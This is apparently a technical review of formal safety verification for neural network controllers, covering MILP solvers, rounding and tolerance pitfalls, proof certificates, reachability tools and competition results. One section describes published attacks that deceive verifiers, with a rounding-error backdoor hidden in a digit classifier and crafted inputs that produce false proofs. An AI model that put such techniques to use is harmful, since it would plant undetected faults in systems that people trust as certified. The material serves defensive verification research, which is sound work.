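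Training made a network with ten units safe in 0.08 seconds and one with 240 units safe in 48 seconds. An older method by the same group, which uses set descriptions that grow exponentially, took 27 minutes for 20 units and ran out of time at 30. The safety check is a small part of the new method's work, and for 240 units, about 98% of the training time goes to computing the direction of each change.

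This training makes a controller safe, but it doesn't necessarily make the check easier. It can also be sensitive to its settings. The cart controller with three units needed 625 rounds of training, and the training failed to reach a safe solution if the learning rate was too high or the training algorithm too simple. Safety alone is a poor goal, because a controller that always outputs the same harmless action might satisfy it. The networks in the size tests were trained only for safety, so those tests don't show how much accuracy the networks lost. In practice, one would add a term that rewards the controller for performing its task.

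In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) change the network so that two evaluations are enough to bound its output above and below over a box of inputs. A function is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output, and a network with no negative weights has this property. Their network subtracts one monotone network, h, from another, g. Its output over the box is at least g at the lowest corner minus h at the highest, and at most g at the highest corner minus h at the lowest.

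The bounds depend on how the network splits the function. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example of 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, which takes values from 0 to 1. With g = x and h = 2 max(x − 1, 0), the bounds are −2 and 2. With g = min(x, 1) and h = max(x − 1, 0), they are −1 and 1. No split into two monotone functions can give a narrower range, because the width of the bounds is at least the sum of the function's rises and falls, and this function rises by 1 and falls by 1. The method is therefore sound but not complete. If outputs of −0.5 or less were unsafe, the check would be inconclusive, although the function never goes below 0.

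Penalising wide bounds during training can push the network towards a better split. On a model of a system of tanks, a light penalty reduced the width of the bounds from 1.88 times the sampled range to 1.00 times. R², the share of the variation in the data that the network explains, fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9998. A penalty 100 times as heavy couldn't make the bounds any tighter relative to the range, and it lowered R² to 0.86 by flattening the learned function.

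For a one-input test function and networks with eight layers, the bounds were tighter than CROWN's and took 1/256 of the time to compute. α-CROWN's bounds were about 5% tighter still but took 20,600 times as long. The structure works less well in shallow networks. With two layers, the bounds were almost six times as wide as the sampled range, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary zonotopes.

Fingerhut and colleagues say that their method doesn't sacrifice accuracy, and the R² of their networks differed from that of ordinary ones by at most 0.011. Even a difference that small can matter when the ordinary network is very accurate. In the worst case, the unexplained share of the variation rose from about 0.02% to about 1%, and a controller with that much extra error might miss its target. They have yet to test the method on a closed-loop system with a neural controller. Their only test over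 several steps used a network that predicts the state of the tanks under a constant input. The tanks are also a favourable case, because a state that starts at least as high as another in every variable stays at least as high, so the corners of a box of starting states remain a good indication of where the states between them go.

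## Can the solver's answer be relied on as a proof of safety?

If the MILP for a safety query has no solution, the controller is safe at that step. This theorem assumes exact arithmetic and applies only to the equations in the program. Gurobi rounds its numbers, so it can report "infeasible" when a solution exists. Even when the report is correct, the machine may be unsafe, because no machine follows its equations exactly.

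### Only one of the two answers is easy to check

Anyone can check a counterexample by replaying it. NSVerify, the tool by Akintunde and colleagues, prints the whole trajectory. In one pendulum query, the target set was all angles of at least π/100, or 0.031 radians, after two steps. NSVerify found a trajectory that starts at an angle of 0.049 with an angular velocity of 0.115, receives torques of −1.54 and −0.93, and ends at an angle of 0.037. Putting the same torques into the pendulum's equations, with the exact sine, gives a final angle of 0.036, still in the target set. A full replay would also rerun the controller at each step to confirm it chooses those torques.

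An answer of "infeasible" gives the user no counterexample to replay. Philipp (2026) makes this point about logic solvers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, writing that their negative answers leave "nothing to inspect". Further simulations add little evidence, because a controller with a very small unsafe region will usually pass them. Running a second solver is a better test, but different solvers can make the same mistake.

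Errors that create false proofs are therefore more likely to go unnoticed than errors that create false counterexamples. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that rounding could in theory invalidate their results. They report no such trouble in their experiments, but the solver's output would have been the same for a false "infeasible" as for a true one.

### A unit that is slightly on

By default, Gurobi accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 0.000001, and it treats a variable's value as a whole number if it is within 0.00001 of an integer. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* explains that rounding makes some tolerance necessary, and warns that big-M constraints often cause trouble.

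The toy system shows why. Its state x starts between −1 and 2, the action is u = −1.5 ReLU(x), and states at or below −1.2 are unsafe. Suppose someone sets M to 1,000,000 to be on the safe side. One of the constraints on the unit's output is then

y ≤ 1,000,000δ.

If δ is 0.0000002, Gurobi treats it as 0, but the constraint allows an output of 0.2. At x = −1, the real unit is off and the state stays at −1, but in the program the next state can be −1 − 1.5 × 0.2 = −1.3, which is unsafe. The solver may return this as a counterexample even though the system is safe. If the exact bound of 2 replaces M, a δ that is treated as 0 allows an output of at most about 0.00002, and the next state can't fall below about −1.00003.

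According to Gurobi, lowering the tolerance for whole numbers often slows the solver and has limited success. Gurobi recommends a setting called IntegralityFocus, which puts more effort into avoiding solutions that rely on the tolerance. Users can also replace the big-M constraint with a rule of the form "if δ = 0, then y = 0", which needs no M but may take longer to solve.

A leak like this can't produce a false proof by itself, because tolerances only add solutions. For a false proof, the solver has to discard a real solution. Gurobi's manual shows this happening with a linear program that has 2,172 variables and a known optimum. Multiplying the columns by random factors only changes the variables' units, so it should make no difference. With factors of up to 10^7, Gurobi still found the right optimum but issued several warnings. With factors of up to 10^8, it stopped almost at once and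 reported "Infeasible or unbounded model". In a safety query where every variable has limits, the model can't be unbounded, so this message would be taken as a proof of safety.

Stricter settings aren't automatically safer either. AIMMS's *GUROBI General Feasibility*, a page in the manual for a modelling program that uses Gurobi, warns that a feasibility tolerance set too low can make the solver falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible. It is better to choose sensible units, keep M small and read the solver's warnings than to tighten the tolerance.

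### Networks that fooled a verifier

Two groups have deliberately produced false proofs with MIPVerify, a tool that checks image classifiers by passing big-M programs to a solver.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network around a rounding error. Near 10^17, standard double-precision numbers are 16 apart, so adding 1 to 10^17 gives 10^17. This means 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 comes out as 0, while 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 comes out as 1. Their network contains a unit that computes such a sum and adds the 1 last. The group tried 8,500 combinations of settings with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and each time all three solvers wrongly reported that no violating input existed. The solvers evidently handled the sum in a different order and lost the 1.

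The group then built this unit into a handwritten-digit classifier as a hidden switch. Slightly brightening the top-left pixel shifts every answer by one digit. MIPVerify with Gurobi reported that small changes could cause errors on 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original classifier, although the true figure was 100%.

A weight of 10^17 is easy to spot, but the group could also replace it with a product of ordinary-looking weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. That version fooled all three solvers at least 92% of the time. As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. The two huge terms then no longer cancel, so either the switch is stuck off or the solver can detect it. When the switch still worked, Gurobi detected it for 98.3% of the test images. They expect that other numerical attacks would get past this defence.

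Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, chose the inputs rather than altering the networks. They trained two small image classifiers to resist small changes to their inputs, and picked images for which MIPVerify had proved that no such change could alter the classification. They dimmed each image until the proof barely succeeded, found the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification, and added random noise of about 0.0000002 to the pixels. Rounding inside the network makes its output vary slightly, and this variation was sometimes enough to change the classification.

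Jia and Rinard tested 64 images with five versions of the software that runs the network, and found a violation in 82 of the 320 cases. All five versions use the same weights but do the sums differently. The version with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the violations. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digits safe but none of the dimmed ones, because its looser bounds acted as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard could still get a false proof from CROWN when they designed the network themselves.

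An engineer who checks their own controller is less exposed to either attack than an authority that certifies networks from outside suppliers. Someone has to add the hidden switch deliberately, and the dimmed images have a counterpart only when a controller comes within rounding error of the unsafe set. Verifiers can also give wrong results without an attacker. Jia and Rinard mention large benchmarks on which MIPVerify and Reluplex occasionally did so.

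### Exact solvers

The obvious remedy is to solve the MILP without rounding errors. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes the first release of the open-source solver SCIP with an exact mode for MILPs. The exact mode accepts any program whose coefficients are fractions. This includes programs that encode trained networks, because every weight stored as a floating-point number is a fraction.

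The exact mode still does much of its work in floating-point arithmetic, but it always rounds in the direction that keeps a bound valid. For example, it rounds a lower bound down. It calls a slower, exact linear-programming solver only at certain points, such as when a bound is too close to call. Hojny and colleagues compared it with ordinary SCIP on a standard set of benchmark problems, with a limit of two hours:

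| Mode | Instances solved | Average time on the 153 instances that all three solved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798 s |
| Floating-point, same features | 235 | 223 s |
| Floating-point, all features | 342 | 118 s |

They estimate that exact solving takes three to four times as long as floating-point solving with the same features, and currently about ten times as long as ordinary SCIP, because many of SCIP's features don't have an exact version yet. The slowdown varies enormously between problems, and the benchmarks aren't safety queries. If each extra time step triples the solving time, as it roughly did for the pendulum, a tenfold slowdown shortens the horizon by about two steps.

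### Certificates

Exact arithmetic doesn't protect against programming mistakes. Philipp found errors in five logic solvers, and several of them, including the widely used z3, had wrongly reported that a problem had no solution. Three programs for checking such solvers' proofs also had errors. SCIP's code is currently too large to verify formally, so Hojny and colleagues made it output a certificate that a much smaller program can check.

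The certificate is built from lists of multipliers for the constraints. In the toy system, the earlier cut came from adding y ≤ x + 1 − δ to half of y ≤ 2δ, which gives 1.5y ≤ x + 1. Adding the unsafe condition, x − 1.5y ≤ −1.2, cancels the remaining variables and leaves 0 ≤ −0.2, which is impossible. A checker only has to do this addition in exact fractions. If the solver branched, the certificate needs a list for every branch, and the checker must also confirm that the branches cover all cases. Gokavarapu proves that the lists together then rule out every counterexample.

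SCIP's certificates use a format called VIPR, which has both an ordinary checker and a formally verified one. The certificates start from the program after presolve, so they leave an important gap: they don't show that presolve itself was correct. A separate certificate can cover presolve only when every variable is binary and all the data are integers, so it can't be used for safety queries, which contain continuous variables. Switching presolve off would close the gap but would probably make the search longer.

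Commercial solvers that work in floating point don't offer this kind of evidence. Gurobi acknowledged in an older manual that its solver couldn't provide a mathematical proof that its solution is optimal for problems with integer variables.

Certificates can become very large. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) split a problem in pure mathematics into 38 parts and solved them with exact SCIP. The certificates took up 14 GB, and checking them took 1,970 seconds of processor time. An earlier estimate put the certificate for a single, undivided run at more than 1 TB. The split had no certificate and relied on a proof on paper. A safety query could be split by dividing the starting set into boxes, and it would be easy to check that the boxes cover the set.

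Some specialised network verifiers also write certificates. The best known is Marabou, which combines logical search with linear programming. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, removed unnecessary facts from such proofs. Their best method made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster, but added 7% to 20% to the verification time.

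Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues for external checkers that are proved correct. *PICID* (2025) writes proofs in Alethe, a format that outside checkers can read. For queries with no counterexample, verification took on average 1.18 to 1.6 times as long as with Marabou's own format. The checks also exposed flawed steps, possibly caused by numerical instability, and the parts of the input region they affected.

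### From the program to the machine

Even a perfect certificate covers only what is in the program. Jia and Rinard point out that an exact result applies to a network that computes exactly, but deployed networks round their sums. Later attacks rely only on this difference between exact and rounded arithmetic, so they work even against verifiers whose arithmetic is sound. Any bounds used to build the program must also be valid. If rounding makes M slightly too small, even an exact solver will solve the wrong problem.

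One solution is to train a network whose weights and unit outputs are all multiples of fixed amounts, so that rounding the result removes the error completely. Another is to bound the controller's rounding error and treat it as a disturbance. If the error in the action is at most E, the program gets a new variable e, with

u = network output + e

−E ≤ e ≤ E.

These lines are linear, and they can also represent wind or a worn motor. The solver picks the worst e at each step, so a proof covers every disturbance within the limits.

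Leaving disturbances out can change the answer. The toy system is safe at every step without them, but its controller never corrects a negative state. With a disturbance of up to 0.05, a system that starts at −1 can drift to −1.05, −1.1 and −1.15, and reach the unsafe set at the fourth step.

Sensor errors can be included in the program in the same way. Akintunde and colleagues assume that the controller receives the exact state, but the network's input can be changed to x + s, where s is a bounded error. If the toy's sensor is off by at most 0.1, the next state is never below −1.15. If it can be off by 0.14, the controller may react to a state of 2 as if it were 2.14, and the next state is then −1.21, which is unsafe. A camera is harder to include, because the program would need a model of how each state looks in an image.

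An uncertain mass also makes the problem harder. It multiplies or divides other variables, so the program becomes nonlinear and needs a piecewise-linear enclosure. Disturbances and sensor errors are continuous variables that don't need their own binary variables, but they widen the reachable set, which can make more units unstable.

### Between the steps

The program checks the state only at each time step. Suppose the cart is at position 4.9, moving towards the limit at 5 with velocity 0.5, and the controller chooses an acceleration of −1. One second later the cart is back at 4.9 with velocity −0.5. Both states are safe, but halfway through that second the cart was at 5.025.

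For the cart, a margin solves the problem completely. If the acceleration u stays constant during a step, the cart can go at most |u|/8 beyond its positions at the two ends of the step. Since u is between −1 and 1, it is enough to check that the position at every step is between −4.875 and 4.875. The velocity changes at a constant rate, so its limits need no margin.

For other systems, the margin depends on how fast the state can change. The program can also include extra copies of the dynamics for times between the controller's decisions. These don't need extra copies of the network, because the action stays the same until the next decision.

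### When the model is itself a network

Akintunde and colleagues' pendulum model uses small networks to approximate sine and cosine, but training doesn't guarantee how accurate these networks are. The method also allows their error to be measured as an average over a sample, which doesn't limit the largest error. For example, the average error could be 0.001 even if the error were 0.1 on 1% of the range.

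The trajectory described earlier gives a rough idea of the actual error. After the first step, the pendulum's equations give an angular velocity of −0.079, while NSVerify printed −0.075. This difference is too large to come from rounding in the printed numbers, and suggests that the learned sine is about 0.006 too high at that angle, where the true sine is 0.049. The other trajectory in the paper, with the pendulum leaning left, suggests the same error.

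An error of 0.006 at every step would shift the angle by about 0.008 radians over eight steps, ignoring the controller's corrections and the pendulum's tendency to fall. That is more than the smallest angle in the eight-step queries, π/500 or 0.0063 radians. The error pushes the modelled pendulum to the right, towards the angles tested in the queries, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than a false proof. In a query about falling to the left, the same error could hide a real violation.

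When a trained network approximates a known function such as the sine, one can compute the network's largest error over the relevant range and add it to the program as a disturbance, or replace the network with upper and lower bounds on the sine itself. A model fitted to measurements of a real machine has no formula to compare it with. Its error can also be added as a disturbance, but the bound on that error has to come from tests on the machine, which cover only finitely many states.

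## When is a general-purpose solver the right tool, and what should be done when it runs out of time?

A general-purpose solver accepts any mixture of linear constraints and 0-or-1 variables. The main alternatives accept a narrower range of problems or give approximate answers, but they are much faster on many queries.

### Relaxing the controller

Reach-SDP, the method of Hu and colleagues, describes a ReLU unit with a quadratic equation instead of a 0-or-1 variable. If x is the unit's input and y its output, then

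y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y(y − x) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or x, so this description is exact. But products of variables make the problem as hard as before, so Reach-SDP searches only for proofs of one simple kind, which combine these constraints with squares. It finds the best weights for the combination by solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem that needs no branching.

In the toy system, x starts between −1 and 2, the next state is x' = x − 1.5y, and states at or below −1.2 are unsafe. The best proof of this kind is

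x' + 1.0625 = ¼(x + 1)(2 − x) + ¼(x − 2y + 1.5)² − y(y − x).

On the right, the first term is never negative for a permitted start, the second is a square and so is never negative, and the third is 0. So x' is at least −1.0625. The true minimum is −1, so the bound is slightly loose, but it still proves the system safe.

For networks with several units, Hu and colleagues add a constraint for each pair of units. Their method encloses the reachable set in either an ellipsoid or a shape with flat sides whose directions the user picks beforehand. They recommend ellipsoids for systems with many state variables, where good directions are hard to find. Each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, so errors can build up.

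*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) replaced the semidefinite program with linear programs. Its method, Reach-LP, uses CROWN to bound the controller's output between two linear functions of the state. For each direction, it puts the worse of these functions into the equations of motion and finds how far the next state can go in that direction.

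This is fast but gives loose bounds, so Reach-LP divides the starting set into pieces, analyzes each separately and takes the union of the results. In the toy system, the true maximum of the next state is 0, but CROWN bounds the state between −1 and 0.5. With four equal pieces, the upper bound falls to 0.125 because the unit is unstable in only one of them.

With partitioning, Reach-LP had a tenth of Reach-SDP's error in half the time. In a longer version of the work, Everett and colleagues report a fifth of the error in 1/150 of the time, partly because a formula can replace the linear program when the starting set is a box. They also applied the method to a system with 270 state variables. Partitioning can't help much at that size, since halving every variable's range would make 2^270 pieces.

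### Branch and bound on a graphics processor

The verifier α,β-CROWN also starts from linear bounds. If they don't settle the query, it splits the problem, either by dividing the input region or by fixing a unit as on or off, and computes new bounds for each part. Gurobi also uses branch and bound, but α,β-CROWN does it without solving a linear program at every node.

The β in the name refers to multipliers that take the splits into account. On the branch where the toy's unit is on, the next state is −0.5x. Over the whole starting range, this can reach 0.5, at x = −1, which is outside the branch. On the branch, x is at least 0, so adding βx can't lower the expression for any β ≥ 0. With β = 0.5, the sum is 0 everywhere, so the next state is at most 0. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that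 this approach turns the bounds for thousands of branches into matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do all at once.

The drawback is memory use. In experiments with branching, the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN stores for each unit took up the largest share of memory, more than the network's weights. This is a serious limit for large image classifiers, but few controllers are big enough for it to matter.

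α,β-CROWN accepts more than networks. Li and colleagues show how to combine a controller, its dynamics and a safety condition in one function, which can include sines and products. For such smooth functions, a condition that holds with no margin may never pass, however finely the verifier cuts the region. Their stability example therefore allows a small tolerance.

The table compares the methods in exact arithmetic:

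| Method | Sound | Complete | Non-convex sets | Discrete switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | Yes | Yes, if everything is piecewise linear | Exact | Yes, with 0-or-1 variables |
| Reach-SDP | Yes | No | Convex enclosure | Not directly |
| Reach-LP | Yes | No | Union of convex pieces | Not directly |
| α,β-CROWN | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks | Yes, as a list of convex cases | Only if the rule fits into the function |

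Reach-SDP and Reach-LP allow the equations of motion to change on a fixed schedule. If the change depends on the state instead, such as when one formula applies for x ≥ 0 and another for x < 0, the user would have to split the reachable set along the boundary at every step.

### What the competitions measured

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Eight teams took part in 2025, and the main track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools, with 24 benchmarks in the main track and six in an extended one.

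*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams choose between cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores 0. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100, so the highest possible total in the main track is 2,400. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which ranged from about 20 seconds to an hour per query.

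| Tool | Score | Queries solved, out of 3,373 | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | Use of a general-purpose solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | MILPs for smaller networks |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | MILPs, among other techniques |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | None listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | Linear programs |

α,β-CROWN also came first on all six benchmarks in the extended track. Vibecheck is a new tool that its developers built in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. Both leading tools rely mainly on linear bounds and graphics processors, but both still call Gurobi. α,β-CROWN gives the solver a MILP with the tight bounds from α-CROWN already in place. Bright, in seventh place, can also hand part of a search to a MILP solver.

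Simple methods exposed most of the unsafe networks in the competition, but most proofs needed a search with branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

Most VNN-COMP queries concern a single pass through a network, and many of the networks classify images. Even ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark with 300-unit networks and a 116-second time limit, only checks the advice a network gives in a range of situations, not where the aircraft goes after following it. A tool that does well on such queries may still do badly over 20 steps, where the errors in each step's enclosure feed into the next.

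Two benchmarks come closer to testing closed-loop safety. In *cersyve*, each network already contains the controller, the dynamics and a function that marks out a safe region. The tools check that any system inside the region is still there one step later, which is enough to show that it never leaves. *cersyve* has only 12 queries, on control tasks with two to six state variables. LSNC-ReLU has 80 queries about the stability of a flying robot whose equations of motion are a small ReLU network.

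ARCH-COMP has a category for complete closed-loop systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, the same benchmarks as in 2025. The organisers don't rank the tools, and they warn that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools.

None of the four tools' descriptions mentions a MILP solver. CORA and JuliaReach enclose the network's outputs with relatives of zonotopes, while CROWN-Reach and immrax use CROWN. The tools mostly handle the equations of motion with other methods, such as polynomials with an error interval. These methods suit the benchmarks, which run in continuous time and often involve sines, cosines or products. In one benchmark, a car follows another for five seconds, with a decision every 0.1 seconds. A MILP would need an enclosure for the air resistance in each of the 50 steps, plus a separate argument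 for the time between decisions.

Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, would suit a MILP better. It has nine small networks, and the previous advice to the pilot determines which network gives the next advice. A MILP can represent that choice with a few 0-or-1 variables.

### Which queries suit a MILP

Li and colleagues argue that MILP methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, and that they work only for fairly shallow networks. Although Li and colleagues develop the competing tool, the competition results support their argument for large networks. Controllers are often small, though, and their own verifier uses a MILP for small networks.

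A general-purpose solver is a good first choice when the dynamics are linear or piecewise linear, the horizon is a few steps, and the bounds leave at most a few dozen unstable units per step. It also suits queries with features that network verifiers don't readily accept, such as switching between modes or an MPC controller for comparison. For a wide network or smooth dynamics, I would start with α,β-CROWN or one of the ARCH-COMP tools.

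With any tool, it makes sense to try the fastest methods first. A sensible sequence is simulation, then a gradient search for counterexamples, then linear bounds, and a MILP only for the queries still unresolved. CORA, for example, simulates random runs before attempting a proof, and if one violates the specification, it confirms the violation with reachability analysis.

### When the time limit arrives

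A safety query ends when the solver proves that the system is safe at that step, finds a counterexample, or reaches its time or memory limit. In the last case the answer is "unknown", which is neither a proof of safety nor evidence of danger.

Even the best tools commonly leave some queries unresolved. In tests for a new VNN-COMP benchmark, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries about image classifiers. It failed to finish 2,994, or 5%. The unfinished share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network.

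An unfinished MILP can still be useful, depending on how the engineer posed the question. If the unsafe condition is one of the constraints, a timeout means only that the solver hasn't found a counterexample yet. If the solver is instead minimising the toy's next state, it might stop with an incumbent of −0.9 and a best bound of −1.5. The bound proves that no reachable state lies below −1.5. That doesn't establish safety if states at or below −1.2 are unsafe, but it may be enough if the −1.2 limit includes a generous margin and no failure occurs above −2. The bound can also serve as the edge of a box from which later steps continue, as described earlier.

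If the bound isn't good enough, dividing the starting set is often the simplest remedy. Cutting the toy example's range at 0 leaves the unit always off in one half and always on in the other, so neither half needs a 0-or-1 variable. The pieces can be checked in parallel. If only 14 of 16 pass, the controller is still safe from all the states in those 14, and an operator could allow only those starts for the time being. When there are many state variables, cutting the ranges of only those that make the most units unstable works better.

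The next thing to try is tightening the bounds on the units. Another option is to run the same program with several random seeds and take the first answer. Relaxing some of the binary variables also makes the program easier to solve, but it can cause a false alarm, which would leave the answer unknown.

Shortening the horizon makes the programs smaller, but the guarantee then covers fewer steps. One way to extend it is to find a region that the system can't leave, as in *cersyve*, and prove that the system is inside it at the last step checked. Otherwise, the remaining option is to change the controller.

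### Repairing the controller

Retraining on counterexamples can fix one failure and cause another elsewhere, because it changes the whole network. It also may not help if the mistake came before the failure. For example, a car about to hit an obstacle may have no safe action left, and the controller should have braked several steps earlier.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for checking and repairing controllers that divide the state space into small cells and choose one action for each. ReachECO computes reachable sets forward until the safety check fails, then searches for other actions that would keep the system safe. If there are none, it goes back a step and looks further ahead. Because each cell can have only one action, it uses a general-purpose solver for discrete problems to combine the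 repairs. It leaves the rest of the controller unchanged.

Changing one cell can alter which states are reachable later, so ReachECO repeats the check from the earliest step affected. Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always finishes and returns either a controller that has passed the check or "unknown", assuming that the enclosures used in the check are valid.

In the main test of ReachECO, a car must not hit a slower car ahead. ReachECO repaired all five controllers trained for this test, and the final checks cover an unlimited horizon. The table gives average times for checking and repair together. "Braking limit" means that the method was given in advance the states from which a crash is unavoidable.

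| Method | Given the braking limit? | Passed the check | Time | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining on failures, same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining on failures, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| ReachECO, repairs limited to full braking | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Further reinforcement learning, ReLU network | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

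The repairs didn't make the car drive worse by the measure used in training. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

Knowing the braking limit saves a lot of time. In a smaller version of the test, the average time fell from 163 seconds to 29 when ReachECO learned which states were already lost, and to 3 seconds when it had the exact limit from the start. In the full version, some repairs required searching at least 11 steps ahead. Without the limit, searching that far over 11 possible actions was infeasible, so the fourth row allows only full braking.

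A second car example shows what an unknown result can mean. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs but failed the check after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. Simulated runs almost never visited several of the changed cells. The old controller may have had a rare fault there, or the enclosures may have been too loose. Kresse and colleagues can't tell which, but the repaired controller has a proof either way.

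These results don't carry over directly to the ReLU networks in the rest of the literature on MILP checks, because those networks have no cells to change one at a time. Kresse and colleagues tried a published method for patching a ReLU network, but it added 2,350 parameters and their verifier couldn't handle the patched network, so the repair ended without a proof. The results also come only from systems with few state variables.

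### Checking while the machine runs

An overnight check is usually acceptable before deployment because it runs only once for each version of the controller. The queries for different steps and starting pieces can also run on different machines. An unknown result delays the release but puts nobody in danger.

A check inside the control loop has to finish before the next action is due. The pendulum that Akintunde and colleagues tested needs a new action every 0.05 seconds, and their fastest one-step query took 0.06 seconds. A newer computer and solver would probably fit one step into the cycle, but looking only 0.05 seconds ahead seldom leaves time to prevent an unsafe state. Other small queries described earlier took 0.004 to 0.039 seconds, which would fit into some control cycles. These times were all measured offline, so they don't show that a solver can meet a deadline every time.

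One advantage of an online query is that it starts from the measured state plus a small sensor error, not from every permitted start, so most units should be stable and the search short. But a control loop depends on the slowest query, and branch and bound has no useful upper limit on solving time. At one query every 0.05 seconds, a solver that is late once in 10,000 queries is late about seven times an hour.

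The machine therefore needs a fallback action that doesn't depend on the solver and will still be safe at the deadline, not just when the query starts. Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop closing the gap. If the gap is 12 metres and the cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, the car can hold its speed while the solver works, because 11 metres will remain at the deadline. If the gap is 10.5 metres, only 9.5 would remain, so the car has to brake now.

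With this rule, a late or unknown answer reduces performance somewhat but does not compromise safety. The rule takes a few arithmetic operations, and engineers can prove it correct before deployment, when they have hours to spare. A safe region that has passed an offline check can serve the same purpose for systems without such a simple formula.

Approximate methods are closer to running online than MILPs are. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) built a robot planner that computes enclosures of the reachable sets for many candidate plans at once on a graphics processor. It gives priority to plans that perform well and have small reachable sets, and it replans as the robot moves. They tested it on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, and in experiments with up to 72 dimensions. The planner runs less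 often than the low-level controller that carries out its plans, so the reachability computation can take longer than a single control cycle.
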